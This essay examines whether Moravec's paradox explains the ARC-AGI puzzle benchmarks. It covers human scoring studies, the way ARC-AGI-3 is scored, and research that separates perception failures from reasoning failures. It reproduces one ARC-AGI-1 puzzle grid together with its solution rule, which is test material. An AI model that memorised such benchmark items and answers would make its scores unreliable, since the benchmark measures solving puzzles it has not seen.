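# Moravec's paradox and its use in arguments about ARC-AGI

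## What did Moravec claim, and what does ARC-AGI test?

Moravec's paradox is the observation, made in the 1980s, that programmers could fairly easily make computers do things that educated adults find hard, such as proving theorems, but could hardly make them do what any toddler does, such as seeing and walking. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Its makers look for puzzles that people solve easily and AI systems do not, and writers often use Moravec's paradox to explain why such puzzles exist. Whether that explanation works depends on what the puzzles require of a solver and on what Moravec said, since several different claims now go by his name.

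### Moravec's claim

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get a computer to do as well as an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). He was comparing two groups of tasks, and he put intelligence tests in the easier one.

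Moravec was generalising from the history of robotics. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that in 1965 AI programs could already prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec rated this well below the performance of a six-month-old child. Twenty years later, little had changed. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves, and a robot that could find and move the pieces was still "complex and unreliable".

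He also put rough numbers on the disparity. He rated the average computer of 1991 a million times more powerful than a person in arithmetic, about even in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception and the control of movement. For these estimates, he compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the retina with computer-vision programs doing similar work, concluded that matching one retina takes about a billion calculations per second, and extrapolated to the whole brain. His list of what computers lacked included "common-sense knowledge and intuitive and visual problem solving" as well as perception and movement, so even Moravec did not treat the hard abilities as purely bodily.

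Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. The resulting abilities work so well, and are so common among animals, that people do not think of them as skills. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so people do it slowly and rather badly, and it feels hard. Human reasoning should therefore be much easier for engineers to match than human eyesight. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", dependent on much older sensorimotor knowledge, which is knowledge of how to perceive one's surroundings and move in them. He also suggested in the book that experts at abstract work use this older knowledge when they find a way to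 picture or feel a problem.

Moravec's explanation implies that some human abilities are harder for machines to match than others, but not that any are permanently out of reach. He expected computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. His timetable began with robots that had about the brain power of a reptile in 2000–2010 and ended with robots that reason in 2030–2040.

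### How the claim widened

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, held a similar view. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he argued that people are so used to everyday thought that they never wonder how it works, and may understand it even less than they understand creative genius. In the *Uncommon Sense* section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he recalls a 1956 program that solved hard logic problems and a 1961 program that solved college-level calculus problems, and notes that robots could not stack children's blocks until the 1970s. Stacking was hard partly for reasons unrelated to eyes or hands. For example, in the section *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky considers a builder that must not reuse blocks already in its tower, a rule that people would call common sense but that a programmer has to spell out.

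Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He thought consciousness comes into play mainly when other mental systems start to fail. In a passage that organism.earth reprints, he infers that people notice simple processes that work badly and overlook complicated ones that work flawlessly. This point about introspection would hold whatever the evolutionary history of the skills. It explains why people misjudge which tasks are simple, but it does not identify which tasks a machine will fail at.

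The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised the observation in *The Language Instinct* (1994) as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of what is hard for machines were abilities of a four-year-old: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Answering a question is not a matter of perception or movement, so the hard category had widened to whatever a small child does without effort. From this Pinker predicted that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

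Mitchell lists four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. Her "Fallacy 2" is the belief that easy things are easy and hard things are hard. Her counterexamples include things that people do without much thought and machines do badly, such as making sense of what they see, holding a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. She adds charades, an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, which requires acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking. She lists complex mathematics, chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages as relatively easy for machines. Mitchell calls this "a form of" Moravec's paradox, and the qualification is needed because she extends the idea to conversation and charades, which rely on language. Language is far younger than eyesight, so Moravec's evolutionary explanation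 does not apply to them without further argument. She was writing in mid-2021, before chatbots made conversation with a machine routine.

Moravec's paradox can refer to three claims. The **narrow reading**, which is Moravec's own, is that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard. The **broad reading** is that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The **evolutionary explanation** is that natural selection refined perception and movement over a very long time, which makes them hard to copy, while abstract thought is recent.

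Any of these can be false while another is true. A program that converses fluently is evidence against the broad reading but not the narrow one. The narrow reading could be true because, for instance, researchers spent their effort on chess and theorems (the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has suggested something close to this), and then evolution would not be the explanation. Or evolution may have made vision and walking hard to copy, and engineers may since have succeeded anyway. In that case the narrow reading was true in 1988 and became false later, but the evolutionary explanation is still correct.

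### What ARC-AGI tests

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at a task doesn't show that a machine is intelligent, and so is a poor measure of progress in AI. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn it, because nobody is born knowing chess, but developers can give a machine any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a given range of tasks, which depends on its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the situations it must handle depart from those it practised on). His full formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, but its core is generalization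 difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over the tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

Such a test needs tasks that nobody has practised, and it must control for what the solver already knows. Chollet therefore created a set of small visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few example pairs (3.3 on average in the original set), made up of an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. The solver works out the rule that turns input into output and applies it to a new input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with up to ten colours.

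The web page ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* shows one of these puzzles, number 3aa6fb7a. (ARC Prize is the foundation, started by Chollet and Mike Knoop, that now runs the series.) Its first example looks like this, with L for light blue, B for blue and dots for the background:

```
Input              Output
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. L . . . . .      . L B . . . .
. L L . . . .      . L L . . . .
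. . . . L L .      . . . . L L .
. . . . . L .      . . . . B L .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .      . . . . . . .
```

A solver comparing the two grids can see that the light-blue cells stay where they are and that two background cells turn blue. geometor's *004 • History*, a log of an AI model's work on the puzzle, lists the same two changes. The six light-blue cells form two L-shaped pieces of three cells each, and each L gains one blue cell. In another log of the same puzzle, geometor's *002 • Response*, the model first proposed colouring two background cells beside the bend of each L. That rule fails on the first example, and the model replaced it with one in which blue fills the missing corner of each L to make a 2×2 square. The solver can check this rule against the second example pair. To answer, the solver copies the test grid and adds one blue cell to every L in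 it. Every cell has to be right, since there is no partial credit, and under Chollet's original rules the solver had three tries.

The rule is useless for the next puzzle. In one puzzle from the dataset *arc agi mini docs geom only*, a 3×3 grid becomes a 9×9 grid, with a copy of the original wherever the original had a coloured cell. The solver has to work out both the size and the contents of the answer.

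Neither puzzle takes schooling, but both take some background. Somebody who did not see three touching cells of one colour as a single thing would get nowhere with the Ls. Chollet took his list of permitted background from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others developed to describe the basic notions that people have innately or acquire very early. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises the version by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, with four systems (objects, actions, numbers and space) and a possible fifth for social understanding. The original ARC-AGI assumes:

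- objects: cells that touch or share a colour belong together, things persist when something covers them, and they affect one another by contact;
- goal-directed action: a change from input to output can look like somebody carrying out an intention, for example a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target (Chollet thought this one useful but perhaps not strictly necessary);
- numbers: counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities below about ten;
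- simple geometry and topology: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside.

Children typically have these notions before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet also described core knowledge as evolutionarily ancient and largely shared with other species, particularly non-human primates. He excluded low-level sensorimotor priors, such as an infant's grasp reflex, as "too specific to be of interest" to anyone not building an artificial body, though he conceded in a footnote that the distinction between these and core knowledge is a matter of degree. He deliberately kept the format close to IQ tests, especially Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test from the 1930s. ARC-AGI therefore draws on old knowledge of the kind Moravec thought hard for machines to copy, but it takes the form of an intelligence test, which he thought easy for them. Chollet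 counted the list of priors among the benchmark's weaknesses because psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate.

There have been three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) is the set described above. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but makes the rules more complex. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe a puzzle in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. They also tried to exclude puzzles that a program can solve by blind search through possible rules. ARC-AGI-3, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces to a preview in July 2025, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a 64×64 grid in 16 colours, with a few keys, a click and no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts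 as winning by trying actions, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. The game waits for each move because the designers wanted it to test reasoning rather than perception or quick reflexes.

All three versions follow a design rule that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* states as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The foundation justifies this rule without appealing to evolution, arguing that the human mind must be the reference point because it is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Many benchmarks pose PhD-level problems that require long training, but the foundation holds that tasks people solve effortlessly and AI does not expose "fundamental gaps in AI's reasoning and adaptability".

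The rule is an instruction to puzzle makers, though it resembles half of the broad reading. A candidate puzzle for ARC-AGI-2 advanced only if at least two test participants had solved some part of it within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize asked for games that people can pick up in under a minute. "Hard for AI" means hard for the AI that exists when the puzzles are designed; the foundation calls the gap "definitionally a moving target" and expects to need new versions as systems improve. The makers of ARC-AGI therefore largely arranged for its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines, so this pattern alone cannot show that things people find easy are generally hard for machines.

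## Does ARC-AGI fit the paradox or reverse it?

Commentators have used Moravec's paradox to explain ARC-AGI, but the benchmark's makers do not seem to have done so. Javier Pastor makes the connection explicitly in *Are AI Models as Good as Human Intelligence?*, a report on the launch of ARC-AGI-2 for the technology site Xataka. He gives the paradox in its broad reading and illustrates it with chatbots that miscount the letter R in a sentence. He then presents the new puzzles as a similar case, because people solved 60% of them on average and AI models about 5%. He also describes ARC-AGI as a test of "perceptual capacity", which would bring it closer to Moravec's own claim, but most of his article concerns abstract reasoning.

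In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman discusses the paradox and the ARC puzzles separately. He states the paradox in Pinker's words and gives what he calls the accepted explanation, that evolution optimised people for some tasks and human designers struggle to do better. Evolution did not optimise people for multiplying large numbers or shifting huge piles of dirt, so calculators and bulldozers easily outperform them at those tasks. The ARC puzzles come later, in a passage on sample-efficient learning, or learning from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, Newman writes, while Waymo was still working up to highways and snow after its self-driving cars had logged millions of hours. He counts finding the rule of an ARC puzzle as another example of sample-efficient learning.

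From the driving comparison Newman infers that evolution optimised people for sample-efficient learning, and in a footnote he lists such learning beside mechanical dexterity among the things evolution does better than engineers. He never says that ARC puzzles are hard because of Moravec's paradox, though anyone who accepts his premises could easily conclude it. (He grants that models' inexperience with pixelated images probably explains part of their trouble.)

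Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* cites 102 works, none of them by Moravec. It cites Minsky's *The Society of Mind* as the leading statement of a view Chollet thinks is mistaken, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs. In a passage from the ARC-AGI-2 announcement, reprinted by Willison (2025), Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize gives the foundation's usual rationale for such puzzles without naming Moravec. Neither Kamradt nor Chollet needs the paradox, because their design rule implies nothing about any general pattern among tasks.

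### An instance of the broad reading

The post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* treats the broad reading as the current use of the term and the narrow one as probably closer to what Moravec meant. ARC-AGI as it stood in March 2025 clearly fits half of the broad reading, but it is weak support for it because the designers built the benchmark to fit.

The broad reading also doesn't explain much. Saying that a puzzle is hard for machines because people find it easy restates the pattern without giving a reason, and it doesn't predict how long the difficulty will last. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Pastor's readers could not have used the paradox to predict whether such a score was two years away or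 fifty.

### ARC-AGI as an intelligence test

Moravec's own list of tasks suggests that ARC-AGI reverses the paradox. He included intelligence tests among the things that computers do comparatively easily, and Chollet describes ARC as "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence" in Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. *The IQ Test That AI Can't Pass*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, likens the puzzles to Raven's matrices and to analogies in which, given images A, B and C, the solver must find the D that relates to C as B relates to A. The puzzles need no camera or body, and each fits in a small table of symbols. Yet the best entry in the 2023 ARCathon, a contest on the benchmark, scored 30%. If Moravec's claim is taken literally, he would have expected machines to pass such a test decades earlier.

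Moravec had some grounds for his claim about intelligence tests. Chollet recounts that in the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions of the kind found in those tests ("A is to B as C is to which?"). The program received each figure as a coded description of its lines and shapes, worked out how to turn A into B, and chose the answer that came closest to making the same change to C. Moravec may have had ANALOGY in mind, but that is a guess. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints the lines before his famous sentence, in which he discusses the makers of successful reasoning programs in the early 1970s. He thought some of them blamed the poor results in robotics on the intellects of those who chose that field. He says it became clear which tasks were easy as "the number of demonstrations has mounted". His claim therefore seems to generalise from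 demonstrations of programs on problems that researchers had chosen.

Chollet explains such successes without appealing to evolution. A program's developers can look at the test beforehand, solve the general form of its questions themselves, and put the solution into code. In that case, he argues, "it is the system developers who are solving the test problems". The designers of IQ tests assume that nobody has practised for them, which is hard to enforce when a team of engineers builds the test-taker. He gives the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, though researchers learned almost nothing about human thought from its methods.

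He kept the look of an intelligence test and changed the conditions that had let developers do the machine's work:

- The puzzles contain no language, pictures of real objects or everyday facts, and Chollet states what they assume, which the designers of ordinary intelligence tests do not.
- Every puzzle in the evaluation set is new, and a private set stays hidden from the developers as well as from their programs.
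- There are hundreds of puzzles with little overlap, so writing a separate solution for each type is unattractive.
- People wrote most of the puzzles by hand. If one program had generated them all, a developer could have reconstructed that program and solved everything at once.

ARC-AGI reverses Moravec's list but doesn't refute the observation behind it. Evans knew what sort of question his program would be given, so he could decide in advance which features of a figure it should compare. An ARC solver has to make that decision again for every puzzle. The old programs support only the claim that machines reason easily once a person has put the problem into a form they can search, which is narrower than Moravec's claim.

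Keeping developers from preparing for the hidden puzzles proved difficult. Callum Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that Chollet's published description was detailed enough for them to guess what the puzzles would be like and generate their own for practice. Large language models (LLMs) also absorb much of what people have written about IQ tests and visual perception. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize with 53.5%, trained an LLM on many synthetic puzzles and then retrained it on variants of each test puzzle as it came up. The 2025 winners, NVARC, used a modified version of this system with more and better synthetic data, and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. If Hackett is right, practice was turning ARC-AGI back into the kind of test that Moravec called easy for computers, and the rising scores are what one would expect from his list.

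Practice cannot fully explain the result, though. Chollet told Patel that an earlier system of this type, by Jack Cole, had also trained on millions of generated puzzles and scored 35%, but that such a system gets only 1 or 2% without retraining on each test puzzle. Chollet took this drop as evidence that the machine was adapting to something new. Hackett disagrees, because the system discards each retrained model and carries nothing over to the next puzzle. Both descriptions are accurate, but the drop supports Chollet on the narrower point that stored solutions were not enough.

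### Old knowledge in a new kind of test

ARC-AGI resembles the intelligence tests that Moravec listed as easy for computers, but it might still fit his evolutionary explanation because its puzzles rely on core knowledge that evolved long ago. None of these writers makes the full argument, so what follows is partly inference.

Patel came closest to invoking the paradox when he suggested to Chollet that our ancestors had billions of years of evolution to learn about physical and spatial properties, whereas a language model receives an ARC grid as a string of digits. A person given the same digits would struggle too. Patel expected models trained on images as well as text to do much better.

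Chollet had supplied evidence that people rely heavily on brain mechanisms that evolved long ago when they solve puzzles. People can quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route through a small number of points on a map by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much weaker in three dimensions and effectively helpless in four, which Chollet connects to brain mechanisms that evolved for two-dimensional navigation. ARC puzzles consist of flat shapes, so the visual system probably does much of the work by grouping the cells into objects before a person starts to reason. This would agree with Moravec's suggestion that experts do abstract work by picturing it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that puzzles about objects become difficult when the objects are only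 implicit or when a solver could plausibly divide the grid in several ways.

Chollet rejected this diagnosis in the interview. He told Patel that language models "for sure" have core knowledge, and that they can easily read the grids as sequences because the grids are small and use only ten symbols. As evidence, he said that an LLM trained on some of the puzzles easily handles small variations of them. He thought the models failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar. Each one needs a new solution, which a model cannot fetch from memory. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduces a simpler set of puzzles in the same format, also attributes ARC's difficulty partly to the need to infer a concept from a few examples.

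If Chollet is right, the evolutionary explanation applies only if learning from a few examples is an old and highly refined ability. Newman thinks evolution did refine it. Chollet says that people evolved to learn efficiently because the world keeps changing, and that many insects survive without this ability, using behaviour fixed in their genes. But he also says it is what "makes us unique", which suggests it is more recent than core knowledge. Newman's comparison with driving does not settle the matter. One of his readers pointed out that a human takes about fifteen years to learn to drive, counting the years before the first lesson, so some of the ability that seems to come from evolution may be learned during childhood.

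The explanation may suit ARC-AGI-3 better than the grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the games require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. Animals explored unfamiliar places and remembered what they found long before humans existed, so these abilities are old in Moravec's sense even when the surroundings are a grid on a screen.

### What the evolutionary explanation predicts

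Moravec's explanation needs more detail before it can yield a prediction about ARC-AGI. Ege Erdil (2024) adds some in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI. He argues that age alone cannot make a skill hard to copy, since basic communication is old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have been under strong natural selection, which happens only if being better at it brings a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication fails the second because it was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it, and the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees fails the first because it is too recent.

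Erdil then argues that genes cannot specify the strengths of the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, and the human genome holds only some hundreds of megabytes. Genes can specify the brain's overall design, how it learns, and some basic instincts, but a person has to learn the rest. Chollet made a similar argument in 2019, that inborn knowledge must be limited because evolution passes information to the genes so slowly. Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain in computation and used far more data. He concludes that where people still do better, it must be because the brain learns by better methods, and that these methods should be best for the skills that natural selection worked on longest.

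This also explains why the paradox is surprising. Selection leaves little variation in the skills it has refined, and people judge a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. Mathematicians may well differ tenfold in productivity, while no two neighbours differ that much in the efficiency of their metabolism. Erdil proposes using this variation as a rough measure of how early machines should take over a task. The larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier that should happen. Erdil expected AI to automate abstract mathematics and software engineering early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses the same proxy for evolutionary optimisation in a study of the US labour market.

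Erdil does not discuss ARC-AGI, but his account can be applied to it. Telling coloured shapes apart is an old and useful skill, and almost everyone with normal sight does it equally well. Finding the hidden rule is more like the general reasoning that he calls new, and people differ widely at it. Patel remarked that about half of test-takers miss some Raven's questions that look trivial, and human scores on ARC-AGI also vary. By Erdil's measure, machines should acquire rule-finding early, and any lasting trouble should lie in seeing the grid. Newman's view that evolution optimised people for learning from few examples implies nearly the opposite.

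Erdil adds that machines make up for their poorer methods with data, which works only where data is plentiful. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to withhold data. The account therefore predicts that AI will do poorly on the puzzles until developers find a way to generate practice material, and will then do well. The ARChitects and NVARC generated such material, and their scores rose, though they remained far from perfect. This part of the prediction was largely accurate, but it depends on the supply of data and could have been made without knowing Moravec's explanation.

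### Is reasoning a separate skill?

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he starts from Moravec's own view that reasoning depends on much older abilities. He speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without those abilities. If he is right, Moravec cannot separate recent, easy reasoning from ancient, hard perception.

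Narayanan argues that Moravec's examples misled him because they came from closed domains, which are narrow and have fully specified rules. One example was STRIPS, a 1970s planning program that solved problems such as how to stack blocks in a given arrangement. Such programs failed on real problems, and IBM's Watson later excelled in demonstrations but failed in practical use. Reasoning in an open domain such as law takes common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. Narayanan also notes that vision was a standard example of a skill that is hard for machines until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had already worked out most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Machines can evidently acquire even an ability that evolved long ago once engineers have the right hardware.

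ARC-AGI falls between Narayanan's two kinds of domain. The grid is closed, with a fixed set of colours, a maximum size and one correct answer, but the range of possible rules is open. Machines' early failures on such tiny problems support his view that success at chess is weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

He added that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, including scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". For mathematics, this was out of date within the year. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses a result, from work with the AI model Fable, that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation.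 Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said its construction is completely new. Mathematicians have no list of permitted constructions to choose from, so this kind of research is not closed in the way chess is.

Narayanan also suggested that AI may be limited by a lack of verifiers, which are quick and reliable ways to tell a good answer from a bad one. This suggestion holds up much better. A program can play millions of chess games and learn immediately who won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out which were sound. Mathematics has verifiers. Tao remarked that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to check, and OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. An ARC solver can only partly check its work, because a rule that fits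 every example pair may still fail on the test grid.

The mathematical results don't decide between Narayanan's suggestion and Erdil's account, because abstract mathematics is both recent and easy to check. Large-scale management would be a better test, because it is also recent but a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Erdil put substantial parts of it on his early list, with a warning about scarce data. ARC-AGI-2 is also informative, because it tests ancient knowledge but its answers are easy to check. AI scores on it rose from about 5% to above 95% in twenty months, which is easier to explain by the ease of checking than by the age of the knowledge.

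## Are the puzzles easy for people, and what made them hard for machines?

Researchers have tested more than 2,500 people on the three versions of ARC-AGI, and each time the average person failed a substantial share of the puzzles. Yet writers who use Moravec's paradox to explain ARC-AGI assume that people find the puzzles easy.

### How people scored

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *H-ARC*, on version 1. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave most of them five of the 800 public puzzles, which are split evenly between training puzzles and harder evaluation puzzles. Each person had three tries per puzzle and learned after each try only whether the answer was right. On average, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles. They solved 47.8% of the evaluation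 puzzles on the first try. Of those who worked on evaluation puzzles, about one in six solved none and a third solved every one they tried.

A quarter of the evaluation group dropped out early, so LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 55.9% and 68.9%. They also warn that such averages describe internet workers at a given rate of pay, who might do better for more money. Only ten or twelve people tried each puzzle, yet 790 of the 800 had at least one solver. For the hidden puzzles of version 1, Chollet and colleagues cite just two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. A writer can therefore give the human score for version 1 as 64% for an average worker or 98% for a very good solver.

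For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own tests with 407 people, who came to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and were paid $115–150 plus $5 per correct puzzle. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60% at the launch. Greg Kamradt later gave a figure of 66% in a Scientific American interview, *AI's Achilles Heel*.

The launch figure and the 66% probably come from different pools of attempts. Chollet and colleagues report that testers succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts on all the candidate puzzles, many of which the foundation later dropped. They give the 66% in their account of the puzzles that were kept. The launch figure is close to 62% and may be the same calculation on incomplete data, since testing continued until May 2025, two months after the launch. Neither the launch figure nor the 66% is an average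 person's score on a fixed test, because each tester saw only about 33 items from a much larger pool.

Both figures also mix easy puzzles with hard ones. AI companies report scores on the 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the foundation shows to outside models but does not publish. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from a chart in the technical report that an average of 4.8 people solved each of these, out of nine or ten who tried, which puts the human average at about 53% at most. The post adds that the pay scheme rewarded people for skipping hard puzzles, so they might have scored higher if they had tried harder. By this estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already caught up with the average tester while the leaderboard still listed people at 100%.

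### What "100% solvable" means

The 100% means that enough testers solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two testers had to solve each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter, since two people out of about ten must finish every level of a game the first time they see it.

Suppose that each of ten testers has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 12.1%. At least two people will therefore solve it about 85% of the time, which is enough for the puzzle to pass. A benchmark made entirely of such puzzles would count as 100% solvable, but a typical person would score 30% on it. Even a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing, so a foundation that tests many candidate puzzles will accept some that nearly everyone would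 fail.

The results for ARC-AGI-3 show how much this matters. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. People finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. (The technical report gives exactly ten testers per game. The published table shows between 10 and 54, and every extra tester makes two successes more likely.)

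The two-person rule supports the foundation's main claim, that people can solve these puzzles without training. It gives much less support to the claim that the puzzles are easy, if "easy" means effortless, as seeing and walking are. Some ARC puzzles come close to that. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 74 of the training puzzles and 22 of the evaluation puzzles were solved by everyone who tried them. But Chollet and colleagues write that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes some deliberate thinking, 2.7 minutes on average, and Moravec expected deliberate thinking to be easy for machines.

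### The scoring of ARC-AGI-3

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it said that people can solve 100% of the games and that the leading AI systems score below 1%. Critics have accused the foundation of choosing its metric to produce this contrast. The rules in *ARC-AGI-3* support part of this accusation.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. To score a model that finishes the level, the scorers divide the baseline by the model's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a model gets little extra credit for beating the baseline.

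The 100% and the 1% therefore measure different things. The human figure means that somebody finished each game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score that counts every failure as zero. People who gave up have no effect on the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) applies the AI's scoring rule to the foundation's records of human play and estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

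The foundation squares the score to separate understanding from trial and error. Without the squaring, a model that needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit. Early levels count for little because a player can pass them by luck. The limit on extra credit stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the score for a whole game. The foundation also changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median after finding a level where an unlucky early choice put the original target out of reach. The new baseline is more lenient, but it still compares models only with people who succeeded.

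The squaring also doesn't explain the scores at launch. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level that a model finishes earns at least 4%. Without squaring, the same level would earn 20%, and the difference is proportionally smaller for faster finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch with 0.5%, could therefore have scored at most 2.5% without squaring. It had finished very few levels. A fairer comparison would have been 48% against 1% or 2%, still a very large gap.

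### Seeing the grid or finding the rule

Whether Moravec's paradox applies to this gap depends on why the models failed. If they could not perceive the grid correctly, ARC-AGI comes close to the narrow reading of the paradox. If they perceived it correctly but could not infer the rule, they failed at the kind of task Moravec thought was easy for machines.

One commenter on Newman's essay in Second Thoughts blamed perception for many of the failures. The commenter wrote that the puzzles models still missed were typically either very large, which makes them hard for a model to take in, or hard for people too. ARC-AGI-3 would make perception harder, because a player has to follow a long series of frames.

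Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this explanation on three other sets of ARC-style visual puzzles. Normally a model receives all the pictures of a puzzle and answers. In their two-stage version, a model first described each picture separately, so that it could not compare them and start working out the rule. A model then solved the puzzle with the descriptions added. Models did significantly better this way. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did almost as well as the strong model working alone, which suggests that the strong model's advantage was mostly in perception. They also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception.

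That 80% probably overstates the role of perception. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that misread a shape might have missed the rule anyway. They also gave the models pictures, whereas nearly all ARC evaluations give them numbers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two formats on ConceptARC. That simpler set from 2023 has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Its makers wanted to find out whether a solver who grasps a concept in one puzzle recognises it in another. Each solver had one try, and the models had a medium allowance for reasoning:

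| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

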